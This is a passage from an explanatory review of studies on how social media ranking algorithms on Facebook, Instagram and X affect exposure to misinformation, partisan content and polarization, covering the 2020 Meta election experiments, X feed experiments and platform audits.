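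The best estimate of how much false content can matter comes from research on vaccines. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) defines a post's impact as its persuasive effect multiplied by its exposure. Its experiments, with 18,725 people in total, measured persuasion by showing participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and asking whether they intended to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Headlines lowered intentions most when they suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, whether or not the headlines were true.

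The researchers then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They combined each prediction with Facebook's count of how many users had seen the link.

Flagged falsehoods did more damage per view, but they drew only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. The researchers estimated that they lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 2.28 points, or 46 times as much, for unflagged vaccine-sceptical content, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, a summary by an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) reports that the most-viewed link, a Chicago Tribune article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks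 after a COVID-19 vaccination, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged misinformation combined. The article described the cause of death as uncertain, but most people who scrolled past would have read only the headline.

The absolute numbers are uncertain. People in a survey read a headline with some care and state their intentions straight afterwards, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may barely notice it and may have forgotten it by the time they are offered a vaccine. The researchers' exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated depends on the survey effects carrying over to real life. The 46-fold ratio is more robust, because it would not change if the survey exaggerated every headline's effect by the same factor. But part of the gap exists because Facebook limited the spread of posts that fact-checkers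 had rated false, which would otherwise have had more views.

Multiplying the 1.1% by 46 would also be a mistake, because the ratio compares effects on vaccination intentions, not numbers of posts, and covers one subject during a vaccine rollout. Some of the unflagged stories were accurate reports of rare deaths, which are more distortion than falsehood because they mislead mainly when people see many of them and nothing about the millions of uneventful vaccinations.

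Duncan Watts worked on both this study and the 2024 review, and the two are compatible because outright falsehood from known offenders can be rare while misleading material from respected outlets is common. *Biased news can be more dangerous than fake news on social media*, published by Knowledge at Wharton, quotes Watts as saying that almost all researchers have overlooked the danger of "information that is merely biased". The Tribune article complicates the argument about algorithms because a newspaper wrote the headline. Facebook's ranking may well have helped the article reach 54.9 million views, and people's willingness to share it also helped.

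### What has changed since 2020

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States, and the programme ended there in April. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write corrections and other users rate them. Rizoiu writes that a note reduces resharing once it appears, but that notes typically appear after the post has gone viral. In March 2026, Meta's Oversight Board judged the notes an inadequate substitute for fact-checkers.

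The strikes that defined an untrustworthy source ended when the fact-checking did, so nobody can now repeat the 2020 measurement on American feeds, or the experiment, by the same test. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that little can be learned from their results about what happens when a platform drops its penalties for repeat offenders, and that exposure "could increase considerably". The 1.1% was measured while Facebook was actively enforcing those penalties, so it should not be quoted as a figure for Facebook today.

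Newer measurements exist for Europe. In October 2025, professional fact-checkers working with Science Feedback, a non-profit, judged random samples of posts from France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Posts with more views had a greater chance of selection, so the results approximate shares of what people saw. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* gives these shares of false or misleading posts:

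| Platform | False or misleading | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25% | 22.6–27.5% |
| Facebook | 15% | 13.2–16.8% |
| YouTube | 12% | 10.6–13.9% |
| X | 11% | 9.0–12.2% |
| Instagram | 8% | 6.5–9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1% | 0.5–1.5% |

Facebook's 15% does not show that the problem has grown more than tenfold since the 1.1% found in 2020, because the two figures measure different things. The European samples contain only posts on chosen topics of public interest, such as health, the war in Ukraine and national politics. If such posts made up a tenth of what people saw on Facebook (an invented figure), 15% of them would be 1.5% of the whole feed. The fact-checkers also judged individual posts, so their count includes misleading ones from sources with a clean record. The European figures are shares of all views, to which heavy users contribute most, whereas the 1.1% describes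 the median user.

Comparisons within the European data are safer. TikTok's share rose from about 20% in the project's first measurement, and YouTube's from about 8.5%. On TikTok, YouTube and X, the samples contained more "problematic" content than credible content, though that category includes borderline and abusive posts as well as misinformation. False or misleading posts with AI-generated images or video hardly existed in 2020, but they made up about 24% of all false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of these AI-generated posts had a visible label.

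Science Feedback also compares accounts by interactions per post per 1,000 followers. Low-credibility accounts got about 11 times as many as high-credibility ones on YouTube and 10 times as many on X, but only twice as many on TikTok. Judged by engagement, TikTok would look like one of the better platforms, although it had the largest share of misleading posts. Budak and colleagues warned about confusing engagement with exposure in this way, though here the confusion would make a platform look better than it is.

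There are no comparable figures for most of the world. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false content, partly because platforms do less to combat it there. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content, and only 13% of that time went to countries outside the United States.

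## What happened when Facebook and Instagram stopped ranking feeds?

To learn how many of the false posts in people's feeds are there because of ranking, researchers have to turn ranking off for some users and compare them with the rest. Meta allowed this during the 2020 US election, as part of the same project in which Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed untrustworthy sources from feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the other volunteers with the usual ranked one.

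Meta recruited the volunteers in August 2020 with invitations at the top of their feeds. The invitation asked them to complete five surveys and share records of what they did on the platform, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* puts their number at around 40,000. About 23,000 were Facebook users, according to project researchers Sandra González-Bailón and David Lazer in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in *Science*. The team predicted beforehand that a chronological feed would make people less polarized, but also less informed about the campaign and less politically active.

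### Three months in date order

The volunteers were heavy users. Those with ranked feeds spent 73% more time per day on Facebook than the average American user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37% more. Turning ranking off therefore cut their time on Facebook by about a fifth. Inquirer Technology reported a fall of around half, apparently because it compared these two percentages instead of total time.

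The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the project's own summary, gives these changes in what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feed | Change in chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feed | Change in chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
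| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

Without ranking, the share of the Facebook feed that came from untrustworthy sources rose from about 2.6% to 4.4%, the opposite of what critics of algorithms would expect. The number of such posts that people saw rose by less, because they spent less time on the site. If the total number of posts they saw fell in proportion to their time on the site, they saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources than people with ranked feeds did.

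The experiment can't show which part of Facebook's ranking reduced exposure to these sources, because the chronological feed removed all of it at once. By 2020 that ranking was no longer based purely on engagement. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021), a statement by Meta's head of integrity, says that from late 2019, among other restraints, Facebook had been phasing out models that promoted political posts because they were likely to be reshared. It says Facebook also limited the spread of posts its software judged likely to be false, pending review by a fact-checker. Guess and colleagues compared date order with a mixture of engagement-based ranking and penalties for likely falsehoods. Ranking without those penalties might have exposed people to these sources more than either feed did.

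A chronological feed has its own bias, since a page that posts twenty times a day gets twenty chances to be near the top. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that such a feed is a poor baseline unless researchers say which posts are eligible for it, and that one limited to friends' original posts would probably perform very differently.

Compared with the chronological feed, Facebook's ranked feed reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources but had about 1.75 times as large a share of uncivil posts. The higher share of uncivil posts fits the argument that engagement-based ranking rewards provocation.

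Ranking also increased the share of posts from like-minded sources (friends, pages and groups that share the user's political leaning) from 48.1% to 53.7%. It increased the share from opposing sources too, from 18.7% to 20.7%, and reduced the share from sources in the middle. Solomon Messing, who opened the exchange of letters in Science, points out that for political posts, ranking reduced exposure to like-minded sources, so much of the extra like-minded content must have been non-political.

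Despite these changes, after three months the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or whether they reported voting.

### Fewer reshares, fewer allies, or no Facebook at all

Guess, Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led another of the project's experiments, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), which removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Exposure to untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, and political news fell by more than half. Because most of the lost news was reliable, participants knew less about current events. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. On Facebook in late 2020, reshares increased exposure to untrustworthy sources even though ranking as a whole reduced it.

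Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that people grow more extreme because their feeds are full of posts from people who agree with them. For half of 23,377 users, Facebook pushed all posts from like-minded sources, political or not, down the feed. These posts fell from 53.7% of the feed to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92. Exposure to repeat spreaders of misinformation also fell, from 0.76% of the feed to 0.55%. The chronological-feed study's figure of 2.6% evidently comes from a broader measure. Participants reacted to a larger proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw, so changing the feed did not remove their preference for them.

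Eight measures of political attitudes and beliefs, including affective polarization and belief in false claims, showed no significant change. The researchers could rule out effects on any of them as large as 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift relative to how widely people's answers vary. They also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as strong partisans or people with low digital literacy.

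Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, went furthest by paying people to stay off the platforms. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks, so the groups differed by five weeks of use.

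People who left Facebook became worse at recognising real news events, by 0.098 standard deviations, and slightly better at telling true stories from false ones then in circulation, by 0.042. For comparison, college graduates outscored other participants on the second test by 0.57. The improvement wasn't significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. However, those who left were less likely to believe three prominent falsehoods, including that the election had involved millions of fraudulent ballots. This is some evidence that using Facebook spreads false beliefs, but it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of groups, friends or the reshare button.

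Leaving the platform in 2020 had no significant effect on polarization. An earlier experiment, with 2,897 users before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced polarization over issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The 2020 results rule out an effect of 0.04 or more. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people saw so many political messages elsewhere during the presidential campaign that leaving one platform made less difference, or because the surveys asked about different issues. Both experiments found small reductions in affective polarization, of 0.06 standard deviations in 2018 and 0.03 in 2020, but neither was statistically significant.

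Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the 2020 estimate of 0.03 were accurate, five weeks without Facebook would have undone about a year and a half of that growth. The experiment was large enough to rule out a dramatic effect on individuals, but not a small one that would matter if it built up over time.

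### The ranking that changed halfway through

Meta's 63 emergency measures, known internally as "break the glass", also changed the ranked feed that this study used for comparison. A staff draft for the House Select Committee (2023) that investigated the attack on the US Capitol describes one set of measures introduced before election day and a second introduced afterwards, when false claims of voter fraud and calls for violence rose sharply.

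One of the later measures gave more weight to Facebook's internal quality score for news publishers. The Select Committee staff note that up to 70% of posts from pages attacking the election's legitimacy came from publishers with low scores. According to a New York Times report that ran in Deccan Herald as *Facebook reverses postelection algorithm changes that boosted news from authoritative sources*, traffic to CNN, NPR and The New York Times rose, and Facebook reversed the change in December. Facebook had set 8 December as the target date for withdrawing the emergency measures, and it withdrew at least 34 of the 63 after that date.

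Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures could have misled readers of the chronological-feed study by making the ranked feed look cleaner than usual. They calculated the 24% estimate of the measures' effect from a separate Meta dataset on views of news links, by comparing untrustworthy outlets' share of those views between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 with their share in the surrounding months.

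Their estimate allows a rough correction. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set to 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59, because the chronological feed's share was 68.8% higher.

- If the emergency measures had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual ranking would have produced 59 ÷ 0.76 = 78.
- If they had done so only from 3 November, for 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the usual ranking would have produced about 68.

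On either assumption, Facebook's usual ranking still showed people less untrustworthy content than date order did, but the difference was 22% or 32% instead of 41%. The two feeds would have been equal only if the measures had cut the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content by nearly three-quarters from 3 November on.

The correction could be too small. Some measures began before election day, and Bagchi and colleagues note that the public doesn't know when most of them took effect. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two studies also define untrustworthy sources differently. Guess and colleagues relied on Meta's strikes, while Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news sites.

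Giglietto and Marino (2026) also found evidence in *Beyond the share button* that Facebook changed how it treated news. They analysed 130,448 widely shared links and estimated how many more views a link got for each extra point on a 100-point rating of its publisher's journalistic standards, holding shares and clicks constant. The estimate rose from about 31,500 views in the second quarter of 2020 to 41,100 in the last quarter of that year, and peaked at 76,900 in the second quarter of 2021. The peak came after the period in which Bagchi and colleagues found the lower share of views going to untrustworthy sources, so the emergency measures can't fully explain the change.

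Bagchi and colleagues object that Facebook's ranking itself changed during the experiment. Guess and colleagues come closest to answering this in their paper when they write that the results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used" as the alternative to Facebook's own. That caveat covers what replaces Facebook's ranking, not changes to that ranking. Science's editors took the objection seriously enough to publish an editorial, "Context matters in social media", which added a prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

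The criticism applies less to the finding on attitudes than to the finding on exposure, at least where falsehood is concerned. The measures reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed, which widened the gap in exposure between the two groups, yet their attitudes still didn't measurably diverge. But several measures also targeted posts that might incite violence, which probably made the ranked feed less angry than usual. A chronological feed might have reduced polarization more compared with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month.

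### Able to suppress falsehood, but not always set to

The same episode supports two conclusions that people often present as rivals: ranking can suppress falsehood, and Facebook's usual settings allow more of it than they need to. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell after Facebook changed its settings, then rose again in 2021. The chronological-feed study's evidence that algorithms protect users depends partly on settings that Meta planned to withdraw. The emergency measures don't prove that algorithms cause misinformation, because even the usual settings probably limited it better than a chronological feed.

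Twitter told the Select Committee that reducing the visibility of posts it had labelled as misleading cut their impressions by 40% in election week and by about 80% by mid-December. These are Twitter's own estimates, and they cover only posts it had already identified as misleading.

Accounts differ on why Facebook did not keep the stricter settings. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, and that Guy Rosen said the changes were always meant to be temporary. In the 2021 statement, Rosen wrote that Facebook turned some of the changes off gradually as warning signs such as spikes in user reports subsided, and left many in place until the presidential inauguration. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who blamed the pursuit of growth. The committee's investigators, in Just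 Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*, found that people who pushed for bold action were resisted more often for political reasons than for explicitly financial ones. In their draft report, they described Facebook's leaders as afraid of angering Republican politicians.

### What the experiment left in place

Meta's involvement matters more here than in a study where the company only supplies data, because Meta also ran the feed used as the control condition. The academics had registered their methods and hypotheses in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a platform could conceivably improve its feed if it knows researchers are studying it. There is no evidence that Meta did so in 2020, when it was also concerned about an election. But *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a critique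 of industry control over such research, points out that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the evaluator who described the project as "independence by permission", still called the studies "rigorous, carefully checked, transparent, ethical, and path-breaking".

This experiment was also as short as the one that removed untrustworthy sources. The Tech Policy Press article, whose contributors have worked on platforms, says that survey results on stable attitudes rarely change in response to short-term changes in a product. A null result after three months is therefore to be expected whether or not ranking affects people over ten years.

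The participants also kept the friends, pages and groups they had accumulated on Facebook, along with any habits or opinions they had formed through years of ranked feeds. Turning ranking off for these people is not the same as never having turned it on, and a later experiment on X found that turning ranking off and turning it on have different effects. Nyhan and colleagues checked for a built-up effect in their own experiment and found that results did not vary with how long people had been on Facebook. This is mildly reassuring, but they still call for experiments on new users.

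The political scientist Kevin Munger accepts the exposure results and thinks they weaken the idea that Facebook was pushing political falsehoods on people. But in *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, he objects to headlines suggesting that Facebook had been cleared of harming politics, because the experiment could not change the platform's history or its influence on the people who write posts. Randomized experiments can miss effects on whole societies, so *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) proposes combining them with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists have had to do.

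Facebook's feed has also changed since the 2020 experiment. Most of what the volunteers saw came from friends, pages and groups they had already chosen, so the ranking they lost mainly ordered those posts. González-Bailón and Lazer note that Facebook has since added posts that its algorithm selects from sources users haven't chosen. The experiment provides little evidence about the effects of those posts.

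## What does X's algorithm add to a feed?

By 2023, X's ranked "For You" feed mixed posts from strangers with posts from followed accounts, as Facebook's feed has increasingly done since. Users could switch to a chronological feed, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. They paid participants $2.50 to stay on that feed for about seven weeks and answer a second survey. The study ran from July to September 2023, less than a year after Elon Musk bought the company, and 4,965 people finished it.

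Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore turned ranking off for some people and on for others, whereas the Facebook and Instagram experiment had only turned it off.

### Less news, more activists

Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts by type of author and political leaning.

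| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

(The last column adjusts for differences between users, so it does not exactly match the averages.)

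News took up less of the ranked feed than of the chronological feed partly because a chronological feed favours accounts that post all day, as news organisations do. Posts from entertainers and activists filled most of the space that news lost. Ranking also favoured popular posts of every kind. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, because 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. The algorithm moved these mostly liberal feeds somewhat to the right. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of political posts in Democrats' feeds, and from 52.4% to 54.2% in those of Republicans and independents. Both groups, however, mainly got more activists from their own side.

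### Turning ranking on, and turning it off

The second survey asked about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. These are the results for the four groups, along with the share who followed at least one conservative account, which the researchers could check for about half of the participants.

| | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
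|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised Republican issues | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. It shifted their views by 5.5 points on the Trump investigations and 7.4 on Zelensky. Each estimate is imprecise (the first could plausibly be from 0.7 to 8.7 points) because only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions on policy and current events, which is more reliable than any single answer, moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (P = 0.004).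 Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this properly.

Turning ranking off had no comparable effect. The index moved by a statistically insignificant 0.017 standard deviations, even though the comparison involved about 3,760 people, which would have made an effect of the same size easier to detect. Neither switch changed party identification or affective polarization. The X and Facebook experiments agree wherever they tested the same thing. Both found no change in affective polarization, and both found that turning ranking off did not change people's politics.

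Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between turning the algorithm on and turning it off to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed found and followed some conservative activists. By the end, their *chronological* feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Feeds recorded before the experiment showed no such difference. People who had used the ranked feed for years would already have been following such accounts. When the experiment turned ranking off for them, they kept following the same accounts and seeing their posts.

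The table fits this explanation. Three of the four groups look similar, and the exception is the group that stayed on the chronological feed throughout.

But the table also fits another explanation. Choosing a chronological feed takes some effort, and the quarter of participants who had done so were older, whiter, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. They might react more to ranked posts than other people do. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics like these, but they acknowledge that they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

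There are two other reasons for caution about the first explanation. Ranking added only 3.7 percentage points to the share of people following a conservative account, which is less than its effect on opinions about Trump or Zelensky. New follows are therefore unlikely to be the only thing that keeps opinions in place, and some people may have kept an opinion after forgetting the posts behind it. Also, nobody in the study had ranking turned on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly.

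Random assignment makes it hard to dispute that X's ranked feed changed the opinions of people who had been avoiding it. It is less certain why removing the ranked feed did not change opinions back. If the accounts people followed while using it are even part of the reason, comparisons with a chronological feed understate the effect of ranking.

### Angrier posts, and not by request

Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by politics and author, whereas a slightly earlier audit asked users to rate the posts. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten posts in the ranked feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 and, at the same moment, the ten newest posts from the accounts those users followed. Each participant then rated all of these posts in random order.

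Posts from the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger. Among political posts the gap was 0.75, which is large for this kind of research. Ranked political posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). The ranked posts made readers angrier but also a little happier, so the algorithm seems to have selected for strong feeling in general and not only for outrage.

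To test the claim, often made by defenders of ranking, that it gives people what they want, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see posts like each one on Twitter. Overall, people preferred the ranked posts by a barely noticeable 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18. So for politics, at least, the algorithm's predictions of what would get a reaction were a poor guide to what people said they wanted. Participants may not have been entirely honest, since few people like to tell a researcher that they enjoy insults. However, they had also chosen whom to follow, and those choices had produced a set of political posts that was calmer than the ranked one.

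Participants reported their feelings about the other party immediately after reading each post. In the later experiment, seven weeks of ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarization, so the irritation may fade, or it may be too small to add much to what people already feel.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to examine which accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and which reached fewer. To balance the sample politically, it compared 188 left-leaning participants with 188 similar right-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer people in the ranked feed, The New York Times 33 fewer and Reuters 27 fewer. The Onion, a satirical site, had the largest drop. Many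 of the accounts that gained reach were political provocateurs.

Right-leaning accounts gained from ranking, but their advantage over politically neutral accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for differences such as how often an account posted agitating material, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Left-leaning accounts still did worse than neutral ones. This suggests that much of the rightward tilt came from rewards for a style of posting rather than a preference for conservatives. But Musk interacted disproportionately with right-leaning accounts, reaching 99 of those in the analysis when an even spread would have produced about 48. Because the analysis is correlational, it can't show that a reply from Musk caused an account to gain.

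Gauthier and colleagues cite research that found Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content years before Musk took over, so his ownership cannot fully explain the tilt. The tilt was still there in the autumn of 2024, when Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X during the presidential election (*Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). Accounts that followed nobody got a right-leaning feed by default. The software had no follows to learn from, so the slant must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from what other users were reacting to.

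### Posts that clash with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, propose a theory of how a feed can drift away from what its user cares about. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users on 19 basic values from a scale by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition and the security of society. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each person followed, and checked which of those posts appeared in the ranked feed. This measure excluded posts from accounts the person didn't follow, which ranking also adds.

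The results are correlations between each person's ranking of the values and the ranking in the posts. A score of 1 means the two rankings match, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
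| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm then favoured posts that fitted those values less well. The correlation averaged −0.15 across all users, which is weak, though it was consistent for Democrats. A second study by the same team found correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the result is secure only for Democrats. Across the whole sample, the algorithm amplified posts expressing tradition, obedience to rules and public order, and demoted posts about caring for others and being dependable.

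The proposed cause is replies, because people like and repost what they agree with but also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded reactions, but the weights Twitter published in 2023 counted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats often argue under posts that clash with their values, their replies would create a feedback loop that brings them more such posts. This would affect Republicans less, because the posts they replied to fitted their values slightly better.

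This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The data include 961 reactions by 149 participants, and if 6.8% of those were replies, the argument about replies depends on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. They also found that the most popular posts on X as a whole fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', which could produce a partisan gap even without any replies from Democrats.

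Stanford HAI's own account of the research, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), says users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table shows the opposite for likes and reposts, which are much more common than replies. If the theory is right, the problem comes from how much weight the formula gave to replies, the one reaction people use to argue. X has since cut that weight, and no one has yet repeated the study under the new weights.

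A clash of values isn't necessarily a distortion either, since a Democrat who sees more posts about tradition may get a better idea of what other Americans care about. It becomes a distortion if the algorithm picks the posts most likely to start a fight, and Milli and colleagues' results suggest that it often did in 2023.

### Is the added content less credible?

None of these findings is about falsehood. Posts that are angry or written by activists can be accurate, and a feed that loses more than half of its posts from news organisations loses some bad reporting as well as good. Gauthier and colleagues measured opinions on Trump and Ukraine, but did not test whether participants had come to believe anything untrue.

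Other researchers have scored the credibility of the websites that posts link to, and two of these audits compared ranked and chronological feeds. Before Musk bought Twitter, Bandy and Diakopoulos ran automated accounts modelled on real users for *Curating Quality?* (2021). The ranked feed showed links to outside sites at about half the rate of the chronological feed. "Junk news" sites made up a slightly larger proportion of the ranked feed's links, but it probably still showed fewer junk links in total.

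*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is the better test, conducted under Musk in November and December 2023. The researchers gave 243 American users a browser extension that restricted them to the ranked feed for one week and the chronological feed for another, in random order. News links appeared in 0.94% of the posts people saw in the ranked week and 3.26% in the chronological week. The sources linked in the ranked week were less politically extreme and less likely to match the user's own politics. The researchers also call these sources "slightly more reliable" in the abstract, but they report no statistically significant difference in reliability in the results section.

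Participants in the ranked week loaded about 700 more posts but saw about 30 fewer with news links. If the mix of reliable and unreliable sources was roughly the same, they must also have seen fewer links to unreliable news sites, which would be evidence against the idea that X's algorithm was filling feeds with links to fake news. The drop in news links is compatible with the increase in activists that Gauthier and colleagues found a few months earlier, since activists can make a political point without linking to a news site.

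Two more audits used view counts, and they seem to contradict each other. In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) analysed about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from 15 to 29 January 2023, after the takeover but before Twitter released its code. Corsi matched posts linking to low- and high-credibility sites by engagement and by the author's follower count, then compared their views. The low-credibility posts about COVID-19 got 19.2% more views, and those about climate change got 95.8% more.

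By contrast, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) found that low-credibility posts about the 2024 US election got on average a third as many views as high-credibility ones. The sample contained 18,884 original posts from May to November 2024.

Much of the difference probably comes from the matching. Large newspapers have enormous followings, which raises the average for credible posts in Li and Gao's data, whereas Corsi tried to remove that advantage. But Corsi matched posts only roughly, sorting them into four levels of followers and four of engagement. The top level of each can contain both a fairly popular post and an extremely popular one, and most of the extra views came from that top group. The COVID-19 result is also uncertain, because it had the same sign in only 84.4% of the random resamples, compared with 97.9% for climate change. Neither study compared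 the views with what the same posts would have received in chronological feeds, so neither measures amplification by ranking.

Among election posts with the same total engagement, Li and Gao found that replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones. Low-credibility posts drew more reposts. On these figures, a heavy reply weight would slightly favour credible sources, even while it stirred up arguments. The claim that such a weight promotes falsehood assumes the opposite pattern, with false posts attracting more replies than true ones. When Li and Gao put X's August 2026 weights into a simulation of the 2023 system, the smaller reply weight made no significant difference to the gap in exposure.

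All four audits rely on links to rated sites, which most posts don't contain. About 1.9% of the posts in Wang and colleagues' study linked to a rated news source, and Li and Gao could label 2.2% of the 40 million posts in their full collection. None of the audits would have counted a false name for an attacker that was simply typed in a post or shown in an image. Science Feedback's fact-checkers judged posts directly, with or without links, but they did not compare feeds. To find out whether ranking adds falsehood on X, fact-checkers would need to judge posts from the same people's ranked and chronological feeds.

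## What changes when a feed is ranked for a different goal?

Platforms have more posts than anyone can read, so they must order them somehow. The realistic alternative to ranking by engagement is therefore often ranking for another goal, such as civility or appeal to both political parties, rather than a chronological feed.

For years only the platforms could test other ways of ranking a feed. Researchers can now do so without the platforms' cooperation, using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them.

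### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension on X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. It flagged posts that expressed at least four of them, which made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

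The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added flagged posts that matched their politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

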